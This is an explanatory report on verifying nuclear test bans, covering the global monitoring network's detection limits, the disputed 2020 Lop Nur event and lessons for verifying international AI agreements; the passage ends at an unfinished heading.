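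A shallower explosion would fit the weak seismic waves better. German researchers also found faint infrasound from about the right place and time. The ground movement from such a small explosion could not have produced it, but hot gas bursting from a tunnel or pipe might have done so. The Soviet Union carried out very small tests in steel chambers, and North Korea could have done the same to recover its scarce plutonium. This explanation is plausible, but it was devised to fit the evidence, and the proposed yield has fallen from tens of tons to about one ton as the seismic limits have tightened.

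The radionuclides remain good evidence of a sudden burst of fission from which only gases escaped, although a bomb is not the only possible source. After a Russian experimental reactor exploded in August 2019, the country's weather service reported several isotopes that form from short-lived gases, including barium-140. A similar accident in North Korea in 2010 seems unlikely. On balance, a very small test is the best explanation of the barium, but the seismic event may have been unrelated.

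### Inspecting the site

An inspection could have settled the question. The CTBT lets a member state request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres, which needs approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. But no inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires North Korea, among others, to ratify it. The CTBTO has practised inspections, and The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* describes a large exercise it held in Jordan in 2014.

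Inspectors on site can detect gas that never reaches a distant station. For the 2009 test, De Geer estimates that xenon-133 at the surface could have reached several thousand becquerels per cubic metre after two weeks. After four months, it could still have been several thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre, near the limit of a good detector. Carrigan and colleagues recommend starting early and sampling while air pressure is falling. They also found that natural radon at the surface rose 10- to 15-fold while they were pumping air into the old Nevada site, so inspectors might be able to use unusually high radon levels to decide where to look.

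If inspectors arrive late, argon-37 may be more useful than xenon. It forms when neutrons strike calcium in the rock and has a half-life of 35 days. More than 50 days after a test, its signal should be stronger than xenon's, according to *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection* (2010). Inspectors could also drill into the cavity to collect debris, which might reveal the bomb's fuel.

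### Neutrinos as proof that no fission occurred

States with former test sites may want to show the opposite, that a chemical explosion there was not nuclear. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues, June 2026) proposes using neutrinos, which fission products emit as they decay. Neutrinos pass through rock almost unhindered, so the host cannot block them, and a detector outside the experiment can check for them without revealing the experiment's design.

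The detector would count for ten seconds after the explosion, long enough to receive nearly half of the detectable signal. If fission would produce an average of λ detections in that time, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ), which is about 5 percent when λ is 3. Seeing none would therefore exclude, with 95 percent confidence, any fission yield that would produce an average of three or more detections.

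For a 10-ton explosion, a detector 20 metres away with about 10 tons of active material could show that the energy had not come entirely from fission. A detector of around 1,000 tons, 10 metres away, could show that fission supplied no more than 1 percent of the energy. The signal weakens with the square of the distance, so at 100 kilometres, even ruling out a fission yield above one kiloton would require more than a million tons of detector. The method therefore cannot find secret tests from abroad.

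It also cannot confirm that an experiment was subcritical, meaning that scientists compressed plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Ruling out a fission yield equivalent to even one kilogram of TNT would take a detector of about 500,000 tons, more than twice the size of the largest one under construction, but the yield that separates a subcritical experiment from a forbidden test can be less than a gram.

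## How small a test can the international monitoring network detect?

The International Monitoring System (IMS) can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, according to the CTBTO, which runs it. It records much smaller events in some regions, and two specialists at an American weapons laboratory say the limit near old test sites may be a few tons. A state that muffled its test could hide a larger explosion.

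### Stations and gaps

When complete, the IMS will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 stations and 14 laboratories certified as meeting its technical standards by the end of 2025. The CTBTO gave the same total, 307, in July 2026. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026) reports that the CTBTO certified an infrasound station in Antarctica in October, which should bring the total to 308.

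The table's last column gives the share of expected data that certified stations delivered in 2024, as reported in the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

| Facility | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data delivered, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 98% |
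| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 96% (particles), 87% (gases) |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | – |

Primary seismic stations send data continuously, while auxiliary stations send it on request from the data centre. Only 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations are due to measure xenon, and 26 of those xenon systems had been certified by the end of 2025. The limited xenon coverage matters because xenon is the main evidence that an underground explosion was nuclear.

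Work had not started on 13 stations. The few that remain pose "the most difficult logistical and political challenges", according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. For the new Antarctic station, the Alaskan team shipped about eight tons of equipment and crossed the Drake Passage in a 77-foot sailboat.

A certified station can also break down. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified, but the northern part of the station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, needed a new section of cable. The network first had full hydroacoustic coverage only after that repair, which the CTBTO announced in July 2026 (*HA08 North repaired*).

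Breakdowns affect small events most. Suppose that only three stations are close enough to record a small explosion, and that analysts need all three to locate it. If each station works 88 percent of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all three are working is

0.88³ ≈ 0.68

so the network would fail to locate about a third of such explosions. A large explosion, which dozens of stations record, would hardly be affected. The University of Alaska Fairbanks reports that the IMS requires each station to be online at least 98 percent of the time, which would raise the figure for three stations to 94 percent.

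### From a signal to a list of events

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, where software looks for signals in the noise. More than 30 of the seismic stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over an area between 200 metres and 42 kilometres across. A seismic wave reaches each sensor at a slightly different time, so the software shifts the recordings to line up the wave and adds them together. This strengthens the signal, while random noise partly cancels out.

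Kitov (2026) explains in *Seismic noise suppression* that combining recordings from an array of sensors in theory improves the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of the number of sensors. An array of 20 sensors would therefore detect a signal about 4.5 times weaker than one sensor could. The real improvement is often smaller because some noise crosses the array as a regular wave and does not cancel.

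The software then compares the average strength of the recording over a short window with its average over a longer one. It registers a detection when

short-term average / long-term average ≥ threshold

In Kitov's examples, the long window lasts 60 seconds and the threshold is 4. The smallest signal the software can find depends on how noisy the ground is at that moment. After the largest earthquakes, the network is effectively unable to detect tests for several minutes over an area that can be thousands of kilometres wide.

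Next, the software looks for detections at different stations that could have come from one source. It uses the known speeds of seismic waves to calculate a place and time that would fit them all. The result is an automatic list of events called SEL1, which the software revises as more data arrive. Analysts review every event in the last automatic version, SEL3, correct or reject entries, and add events the software missed. Events that meet fixed quality criteria go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which the CTBTO distributes to member states.

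The first automatic list of events, SEL1, contains more false events than real ones. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 587,407 SEL1 events from October 2013 to November 2023, about 160 a day. More than 58 percent had no match in a list that analysts had reviewed.

That percentage overstates how often the software reported an event when none had occurred. The researchers counted an automatic event as genuine only if the reviewed list had one within 5 degrees (about 550 kilometres) and 60 seconds, with matching signals at two or more stations. If the software detected a real earthquake but placed it 600 kilometres away, the event counted as false. These were also not false alarms about nuclear tests, because SEL1 does not identify what caused an event.

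Many false events are artifacts of how the software combines signals. The signals may be real but come from unrelated sources, far apart, that happen to fit a single place and time. The IMS is prone to this because its stations are few and widely spaced. The software that produced SEL1 also considered only the stations that had detected a signal, whereas an analyst checks whether the other stations should have recorded an event of that size.

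If station 1 would detect such an event with probability p₁, station 2 with probability p₂, and so on, the chance that they all miss it is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Suppose five working stations recorded nothing. If each had an 80 percent chance of detecting the event, the probability that all five would miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so the event is almost certainly false. If each had only a 10 percent chance, the probability is 59 percent, and the lack of detections is weak evidence against the event. Stations usually have a low chance of detecting a very small test, so this check is least useful for those tests.

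Cohen and colleagues built the same reasoning into a program that sorts genuine events from false ones. They set it to keep 95 percent of genuine events. A basic version, which used depth, magnitude and the number of stations, rejected 30 percent of the false ones. Adding scores for how well the detections, non-detections, arrival times and amplitudes fitted the supposed event raised this to 59 percent, and a more complex program rejected 72 percent.

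This could save analysts a lot of work, but at that setting the program would also discard one genuine event in 20, or roughly 1,300 a year. Using it to decide which events analysts examine first would be safer. The researchers kept the program from using an event's location directly, because a state could exploit a rule that treated events in some places as less credible.

The CTBTO is changing its own software in a similar way. In 2025 its technical working group approved NET-VISA as the new starting point for analysts. The program calculates which set of events would best explain the detections across the whole network.

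### What does 500 tons mean?

The network's designers aimed to detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. In February 2026 the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, put its present capability at about 500 tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, quotes Floyd as saying that the system can detect nuclear tests of that size, but the statement on the CTBTO's website refers to "identifying events consistent with nuclear test explosions".

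The second wording is more accurate. The IMS can detect events far below 500 tons, such as the two small ones in western China in June 2020, but below 500 tons it may record too little to show what happened. Even above that size, an event "consistent with" a nuclear test could be a chemical explosion.

No single yield can describe the limit everywhere, because seismic stations respond to the strength of the waves and not directly to the yield. The two formulas used earlier for Semipalatinsk, where P-waves travel well, and Nevada, where they travel poorly, give these yields for the same body-wave magnitude:

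| Smallest mb detected | Yield at Semipalatinsk | Yield at Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 250 tons | 1,260 tons |
| 3.5 | 54 tons | 300 tons |
| 3.0 | 12 tons | 73 tons |

These yields are rough because both formulas come mainly from larger explosions. But they show that a network equally sensitive in both places could detect a test in Kazakhstan and miss one five or six times as large at the Nevada site.

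The stations are also unevenly spread. Of the 34 arrays Kitov counts, 26 are in Eurasia, five in North America, two in Australia, one in Africa and none in South America. Small tests should therefore be easiest to detect in Eurasia, which includes the Chinese and North Korean test sites and the former Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

The detection limit at a given place changes from hour to hour with background noise and with which stations are working. The CTBTO tracks it by threshold monitoring, which uses software to calculate the largest event that could have gone unnoticed at a given place and time. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, has supplied a new interface for the system and 20 years of past results. These local estimates are more useful than a worldwide average for judging an alleged test, because they can show whether the network should have recorded an explosion of the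 supposed size at that place and time.

### Six tests out of six

The IMS detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the first in 2006, when the network was far from complete. *More than 300 seismic, underwater and atmospheric listening stations* (Kalau, 2026) makes the broader claim that the network has never missed a confirmed test.

That claim covers only confirmed tests. A secret test that no instrument recorded would probably never be confirmed, so it could not count against the network. India's announced tests of 13 May 1998 remain unconfirmed because no station found a signal from them. The 26 Soviet explosions that seismologists later found in Central Asian archives show that a monitoring system can miss tests for decades without anyone knowing.

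Six successes are also too few to establish a low failure rate. A network that missed 39 percent of tests would still have about a 5 percent chance of detecting six in a row. Because North Korea announced all six tests and carried them out at one site in a well-monitored region, they provide little evidence about whether the network would detect a secret 50-ton test in another part of the world.

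Small earthquakes provide a better check because they are common and dense local networks record many that distant stations might miss. Comparing a local catalogue with the IMS bulletin shows what proportion of events of each size the IMS found in that region. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty, said in October 2026 that the system was more effective than its negotiators had envisioned, but that very low-yield explosions could still escape detection (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

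### Finding a weak signal by its likeness to an old one

Waveform cross-correlation can find signals too weak for the ordinary detector. Two events close together, with similar sources, send waves through the same rock to a given station, so their recordings have nearly the same shape even if one event is far larger. Software takes the recording of a known event, slides it along new data and calculates at each step how well the two match:

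C = Σ(xᵢ × yᵢ) / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

Here x is the old recording, y is the new data, and i numbers the readings. C is 1 if the shapes are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Making every y ten times smaller leaves C unchanged, so the recording of a large old test can serve as a template for a tiny new one.

Kitov tested how much noise cross-correlation could tolerate by adding artificial random noise to an Australian array's recording of a magnitude 6 earthquake near Japan in March 2022. The ordinary detector lost the earthquake when the noise was about as strong as the signal's peak, but cross-correlation still found it when the noise was ten times stronger. A tenfold improvement is one unit of magnitude, or a factor of about 20 in yield with the Semipalatinsk formula. Real noise is harder to deal with than random noise because parts of it can resemble the signal.

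In a few trials at the IDC, analysts who started from a list produced by cross-correlation found 50 to 100 percent more events that met the bulletin's criteria than the official bulletin had listed from the same data. Most of the extra events were presumably small earthquakes, but the trials are direct evidence that the normal procedure misses events that the stations have recorded.

Liang cites a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Livermore laboratory estimated that templates from known test sites might let the IMS detect explosions "down to a few tons of TNT yield or less". This is plausible because the same method had a detection limit of about a ton in the search for a North Korean test in May 2010, although that search relied on a station much closer to the test site than most IMS stations are.

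The method works less well for a test at a new site, where there may be no earlier explosion or earthquake nearby to serve as a template. Calculated seismograms can replace some of the missing templates, and Kitov reports that they are almost as effective as recorded ones. The IDC is preparing cross-correlation software for detailed studies of particular events, a service the treaty provides for.

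### Muffled explosions

A state could also reduce a test's seismic signal by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. According to Liang's summary of the National Research Council's 2012 report, the largest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in a salt dome. The council expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. A 300-ton explosion would then produce the same seismic signal as one of about 4 tons in salt, or 8 to 15 tons in hard rock.

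All these apparent yields are far below the network's general limit of 500 tons. The IMS might still detect the explosion if it took place near a known test site with good templates. A state planning such a test could not be sure how much the cavity would weaken the seismic waves, and the council thought this uncertainty "would present a difficult technical challenge". Decoupling also does not stop xenon from leaking.

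A state can learn more from a hidden test with a higher yield. The council judged that explosions below 100 tons could help a state check weapon safety and develop simple low-yield fission bombs. Between 100 tons and one kiloton, a state could also improve its implosion designs and test compact weapons. The IMS makes the larger tests much riskier to attempt, but it does not prevent all useful testing.

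### National networks

Governments also use their own instruments, which can be more sensitive in the places that concern them most. The IMS has to cover the whole earth with 50 primary seismic stations, whereas a government can put several near one country's test site. National systems also include satellites that detect light and aircraft that collect debris, neither of which the IMS has.

The CTBTO gives member states software for combining IMS data with recordings from local and regional stations. The added recordings can greatly improve the analysis of a small event, as those from regional stations did for the Lop Nur earthquake of March 2003.

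Other countries often cannot check a government's secret data, so an accusation based only on a national network requires them to trust the accuser. IMS data, by contrast, go to every member state that wants them, and a government that disputes a finding can have its own scientists repeat the analysis.

### An unfinished treaty and unpaid dues

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it. But the treaty takes effect only after all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it, and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

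The IMS can operate despite the delay, but on-site inspections, which could resolve a doubtful event, cannot take place. Floyd told Kommersant that about 250 experts were practising an inspection in Namibia in November 2026. The treaty's formal procedure for asking another state to explain a suspicious event is also not yet in force. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states agree in the meantime on voluntary measures to show that activity at their former test sites complies with the ban. These measures would help most with explosions too small for the network to detect, but they require the consent of the states under suspicion.

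Money is a more immediate problem for the network. By the end of 2025, member states had paid 84.3 percent of that year's dollar dues, down from 95.4 percent a year earlier, and the share of euro dues paid fell by a similar amount. Only 104 states had paid in full. The 2026 budget is the same as for 2025, about $139 million at the CTBTO's budget exchange rate, with no increase for inflation. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems were threatening global monitoring.

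Members have paid late before. The United States lost its vote in the organisation in May 2007 because it owed $38 million, according to The Washington Times (2007). A critical article from the Hudson Institute puts the American contribution at $29 million a year, about a fifth of the present budget.

The shortage comes as many stations need new equipment. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on replacing or renovating equipment at 62 facilities and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to. One was for the radionuclide station at Takasaki, Japan, which had detected xenon from North Korea's 2013 test. Member states gave up $9.9 million of an earlier budget surplus to help maintain the network.

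Auxiliary seismic stations are especially vulnerable because the treaty requires each host country to pay for running its own, which some developing countries struggle to do. The European Union and several governments have helped, and two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operation in 2025.

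## Did China conduct a nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020?

The public evidence does not show whether China conducted a nuclear test in June 2020. On 22 June, a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a very small seismic event in north-western China, with waves somewhat like an explosion's. American officials say it was a muffled nuclear test near Lop Nur, China's test site, and China denies it. Neither government has published evidence, such as a detection of radioactive xenon, that would settle whether the event was nuclear.

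### The accusation

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had conducted "nuclear explosive tests", one of them on 22 June 2020 (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired the day before. DiNanno also said that China had hidden its activities by decoupling, the use of a large cavity to muffle an explosion, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

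American officials had raised suspicions before. In 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". But according to Liang, DiNanno was the first to accuse China directly of violating its obligations as a CTBT signatory.

DiNanno gave a date but no time or magnitude. His colleague Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave both in a talk on 17 February, transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). He said the station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan detected a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, because the record did not resemble an earthquake or the many small charges of a mine blast. Six days later in Geneva, he called it "a probable explosion",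 according to the Associated Press's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The seismic graphs cannot show that the explosion involved a nuclear chain reaction, although Yeaw also said this was "pretty obvious" from them. Christopher Wright, who co-wrote the studies of the Vela flash, pointed out in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a few tons of chemical explosive could have caused the shaking.

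### China's denial and two statements from Vienna

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded on the day of DiNanno's speech that the monitoring network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

China based its denial on that statement. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said the statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). But a muffled test could produce a signal far below the network's 500-ton limit, which Floyd had also mentioned.

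On 17 February, after Yeaw had given the time of the alleged test, the CTBTO reported two very small events 12 seconds apart and said that it could not assess their cause with confidence. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) found it unclear why the CTBTO had not mentioned the events earlier, and suggested that the organisation might have been in contact with Washington.

A simpler explanation is that analysts now knew which minute to examine. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found only one event for the region that day in the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin, 80 minutes later. The two small events were therefore missing from the list analysts would normally consult.

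Even so, the CTBTO's two statements are hard to reconcile, because data too weak to show what caused the events are also too weak to show that the events were inconsistent with a test. Floyd (2026) acknowledged on 23 February, in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, that the network cannot determine the origin of everything it records.

### A weak signal at one station

Before Yeaw gave the time, the arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis had searched public seismic data for 22 June and found no sign of an explosion near the test site, according to Michigan Public (2026). NORSAR then found a small signal at 09:18 from the Lop Nur region. Liang quotes NORSAR's finding that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, as is common in explosions. NORSAR added that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could neither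 confirm nor refute the allegation.

An earthquake sends strong P-waves in some directions and strong S-waves in others, so a station where the S-waves are weak can record a P-to-S ratio like an explosion's. Stations in other directions would reveal the difference, but NORSAR had only one good recording. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, said the event could still have been natural (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

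In August, the German research institute SWP called the evidence inconclusive in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) but recommended that Germany seriously consider the possibility of a violation. The paper mentions recordings from national monitoring stations but doesn't name the stations or describe what they recorded. Osugi reports NORSAR's view that only the Kazakh station, Makanchi, had detected the events, and ThePrint also credits that station with detecting both. Until someone identifies another recording, the seismic case depends on Makanchi.

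### Were the two events a blast and a collapse?

SWP suggests that an explosion caused the first event and the collapse of its cavity caused the second. The CTBTO's published positions are 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, and a degree of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, so the distance between them is

north–south: 0.43 × 111 ≈ 48 kilometres

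east–west: 0.41 × 111 × cos(40.9°) ≈ 34 kilometres

distance: √(48² + 34²) ≈ 59 kilometres

A cavity collapses where the explosion took place, so SWP's explanation fails if both positions are accurate to within a few kilometres, but they are probably much less accurate. A single array of sensors estimates an event's direction from the order in which the waves reach each sensor, and its distance from the gap between the P-waves and S-waves. Both positions are roughly 870 kilometres from Makanchi, in directions less than 4 degrees apart. An error of a few degrees would not be surprising with such a weak signal. The second event's first waves also arrived while the ground was still shaking from the first event.

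The 59 kilometres therefore do not rule out a collapse, but the published positions do not support one either. Two small earthquakes could also happen 12 seconds apart. A collapse also fits poorly with decoupling, because a cavity muffles an explosion best when its walls withstand the pressure. The direction of the first ground motion at Makanchi could provide a check.

Accounts also differ about where the events happened. SWP places the source beneath the test site and Yeaw "right near" it, while Osugi notes that the CTBTO's positions are more than 100 kilometres away. Seen from Makanchi, the test site lies in a direction between the two positions but is roughly 100 kilometres closer. With the wave speeds used earlier for the Kara Sea event, a distance error of 100 kilometres would require an error in the gap between P-waves and S-waves of

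100 × (1/4.6 − 1/8) ≈ 9 seconds

That would be a serious mistake with a clear recording, but an analyst might misidentify the later wave in a faint one and be wrong by that much. The CTBTO gave no margins of error for its published coordinates, so the test site remains a possible location, although the coordinates themselves lie elsewhere.

Yeaw described a "singular explosion" and did not mention a second event. He was contrasting the signal with a mine blast, in which charges go off fractions of a second apart, so his description could apply to either of the CTBTO's two events.

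### Ten tons or four hundred?

Yeaw said the yield could not be determined from the magnitude alone because it also depends on how much the cavity weakened the seismic waves. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, says Yeaw estimated 10 tons if the device was in direct contact with hard rock, or 5 tons for a conventional explosive. These figures are not in the Hudson transcript, so Yeaw may have given them elsewhere. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons.

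These estimates are reasonable. If 2.75 is a body-wave magnitude, the formula for Semipalatinsk gives

Y = 10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) ≈ 0.005 kilotons, or 5 tons

and the Nevada formula gives 36 tons. Both formulas are only a rough guide at this size.

The estimates reach hundreds of tons only if multiplied by an assumed decoupling factor. Yeaw mentioned factors of "20, 40, or even more". Kitov cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities where the factor was only about 5 to 10. The table shows NORSAR's range and the 10-ton estimate multiplied by several factors.

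| Decoupling factor | From 3 tons | From 10 tons | From 15 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 100 | 150 |
| 20 | 60 | 200 | 300 |
| 40 | 120 | 400 | 600 |

SWP calculates a yield of 200 to 400 tons in this way and argues that such a high yield "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion, since permitted chemical experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is that high only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to suppose it did is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test. If the explosion was not muffled, the signal fits a chemical explosion of a few tons.

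DiNanno's phrase "hundreds of tons" does not support the larger figure either, because he used it to describe tests that China was preparing. When a reporter asked whether China had carried out any tests of that size, Yeaw said he had no more information.

Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But a salt lake on the surface does not show that there is a thick salt deposit underground, and Liang writes that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock, where decoupling works less well than in salt.

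### Satellite images and a search for small events

A large muffled test requires a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton explosion needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, an explosion of 200 to 400 tons would need a cavity about 12 to 15 metres in radius, and workers would have to remove roughly 7,000 to 13,000 cubic metres of rock.

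Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant changes. This is weak evidence against a test. Workers could have dug the cavity before March, or China could have used another part of the site. A small explosion deep in a tunnel might also leave no mark visible by satellite three days later.

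Other images show that China has expanded Lop Nur in recent years. *Science* mentions three new tunnels and drilling rigs 30 metres tall. The work makes future tests more plausible but is little evidence of whether China conducted one in June 2020, and SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites.

Kitov looked for seismic events that the CTBTO's normal procedure had missed. He reprocessed recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 for a region about 750 kilometres across around Lop Nur, using 76 past events as templates for cross-correlation. The software found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, but no analyst reviewed them. Kitov knew the date only from the news and did not discuss the signal at 09:18. His method combines detections from different stations to identify an event, so it could easily miss one that only Makanchi had recorded clearly.

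The search is more useful for showing how common small events are in the region. Two-thirds of the 30 events occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which led Kitov to suspect that most came from mining and other industry. The alleged test falls within those hours, although a test crew might well work then too. The CTBTO's regional list is complete only down to about magnitude 4, so it would often omit an event of magnitude 2.75.

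The only event the CTBTO listed for that day, at 10:38 UTC, is almost certainly the magnitude 4.1 earthquake that Rodgers and Bermudez found in the American catalogue. They placed it about 200 kilometres from the test site and 10 kilometres deep, so it is irrelevant to the allegation.

### What the United States has not released

American officials may have better evidence than the Makanchi recording. Ford finds the accusation "highly credible", partly because seismic waves could not have revealed that China was preparing tests of hundreds of tons. That information must have come from intelligence. He also recalls that officials expressed concern about Lop Nur in a State Department report of June 2020, which they had drafted before the alleged test and which had a classified annex.

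Ford knows the subject well but is not a neutral judge. He once held DiNanno's job, supervised both DiNanno and Yeaw at different times, and supports small American nuclear tests. His argument shows that the United States had intelligence about China's preparations, but not that any of it concerned 22 June.

When reporters asked Yeaw whether the conclusion depended on other intelligence, he referred them back to the seismic data. A former senior American official said in a CNN report carried by KRDO that information about the 2020 test had been declassified. The Washington Post reported in March that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests, according to United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. In February, the Polish research institute PISM noted in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium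 by China* (2026) that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. Yeaw repeated the charge in April in his *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (2026) but gave no new evidence.

The strength of the seismic evidence depends on whether the agencies began with the date or with the signal. If an intercepted message pointed to a test on 22 June and analysts then found an explosion-like signal from that area, the match would be strong evidence. If they searched years of recordings for anything suspicious near Lop Nur, they would probably have found a few natural events that looked like explosions. Kitov's software found about ten possible events a day in the wider region. Officials have not said publicly which came first.

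### Comparison with the Vela flash

The 1979 and 2020 cases both depend on a signal near the limit of what one installation could record, and in both the United States kept supporting evidence secret. But the Vela satellite recorded a double flash, which points more specifically to a nuclear explosion than any feature of a seismic wave does. Attributing a test in 2020 would be much easier than in 1979, because a nuclear explosion under Lop Nur would almost certainly be China's.

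The politics are nearly the reverse of those in 1979, when a confirmed test would have caused trouble for President Carter. President Trump had already announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. China's representative in Geneva called the accusation "merely a pretext" for American testing. The energy secretary later said that the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

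China also has a motive to test and to deny doing so. It has carried out only 45 known tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and is expanding its arsenal. These motives do not show who is right, but they are a good reason to want independent evidence.

### What could settle the question?

China may already have the most useful evidence. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, told *Science* that the China Earthquake Administration's network surely holds relevant recordings. With data from several stations close to the event, seismologists could locate it much more accurately and perhaps measure its depth. A source 10 kilometres down would rule out a test, while a shallow one directly under the tunnels would make an explosion much more likely.

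China keeps most of that network's data from foreigners. According to Yeaw, China has also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to Nevada, but SWP reports that both countries declined.

Inspectors could still look for evidence of a June 2020 test at Lop Nur. The xenon from a test would have decayed long ago, but a cavity could remain. *Science* describes searching for cavities with instruments that measure small changes in gravity or in how well the ground conducts electricity. If inspectors found a cavity, they could drill into it for longer-lived debris. Until the CTBT takes effect, an inspection would require China's consent.

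On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with the allegations against China. Recordings of the blast could help seismologists judge whether the Makanchi signal came from an explosion muffled by a cavity.

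## Can the arrival of an AI capability be confirmed in the same way?

Outsiders can sometimes confirm a new AI capability about as firmly as chemists confirmed the first Soviet bomb from its debris. For example, when an AI model proves a theorem, a computer can check the proof. Most capabilities are harder to confirm because they develop gradually and test scores depend on how the test is run. A model that a company keeps secret also releases no physical by-product that outsiders could detect.

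### What researchers borrow from nuclear verification

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how states verify three kinds of nuclear agreement, including test bans, and asked what would carry over to AI. In both fields, inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets and keep track of equipment that also has peaceful uses. But states would probably accept less of a burden from AI treaties, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority.

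Baker's practical proposals draw little on test detection. They apply to training, the stage at which a model learns from data, in cases where it requires thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would verify the chips and their built-in monitoring mechanisms, much as they now verify stocks of nuclear material. This could show how much computing a state has done, but not what the resulting model can do. One of Baker's sample rules would stop training once a model's hacking ability reached a set level on "some objective benchmark", so it would need a reliable test of that ability.

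Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) emphasises that AI has no equivalent, because methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) copies language from arms treaties that lets each side watch the other with satellites and intercepts. It also encourages insiders to report violations, because remote monitoring would miss some dangerous projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centres could often replace technical methods that do not work yet.

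### A proof that a computer can check

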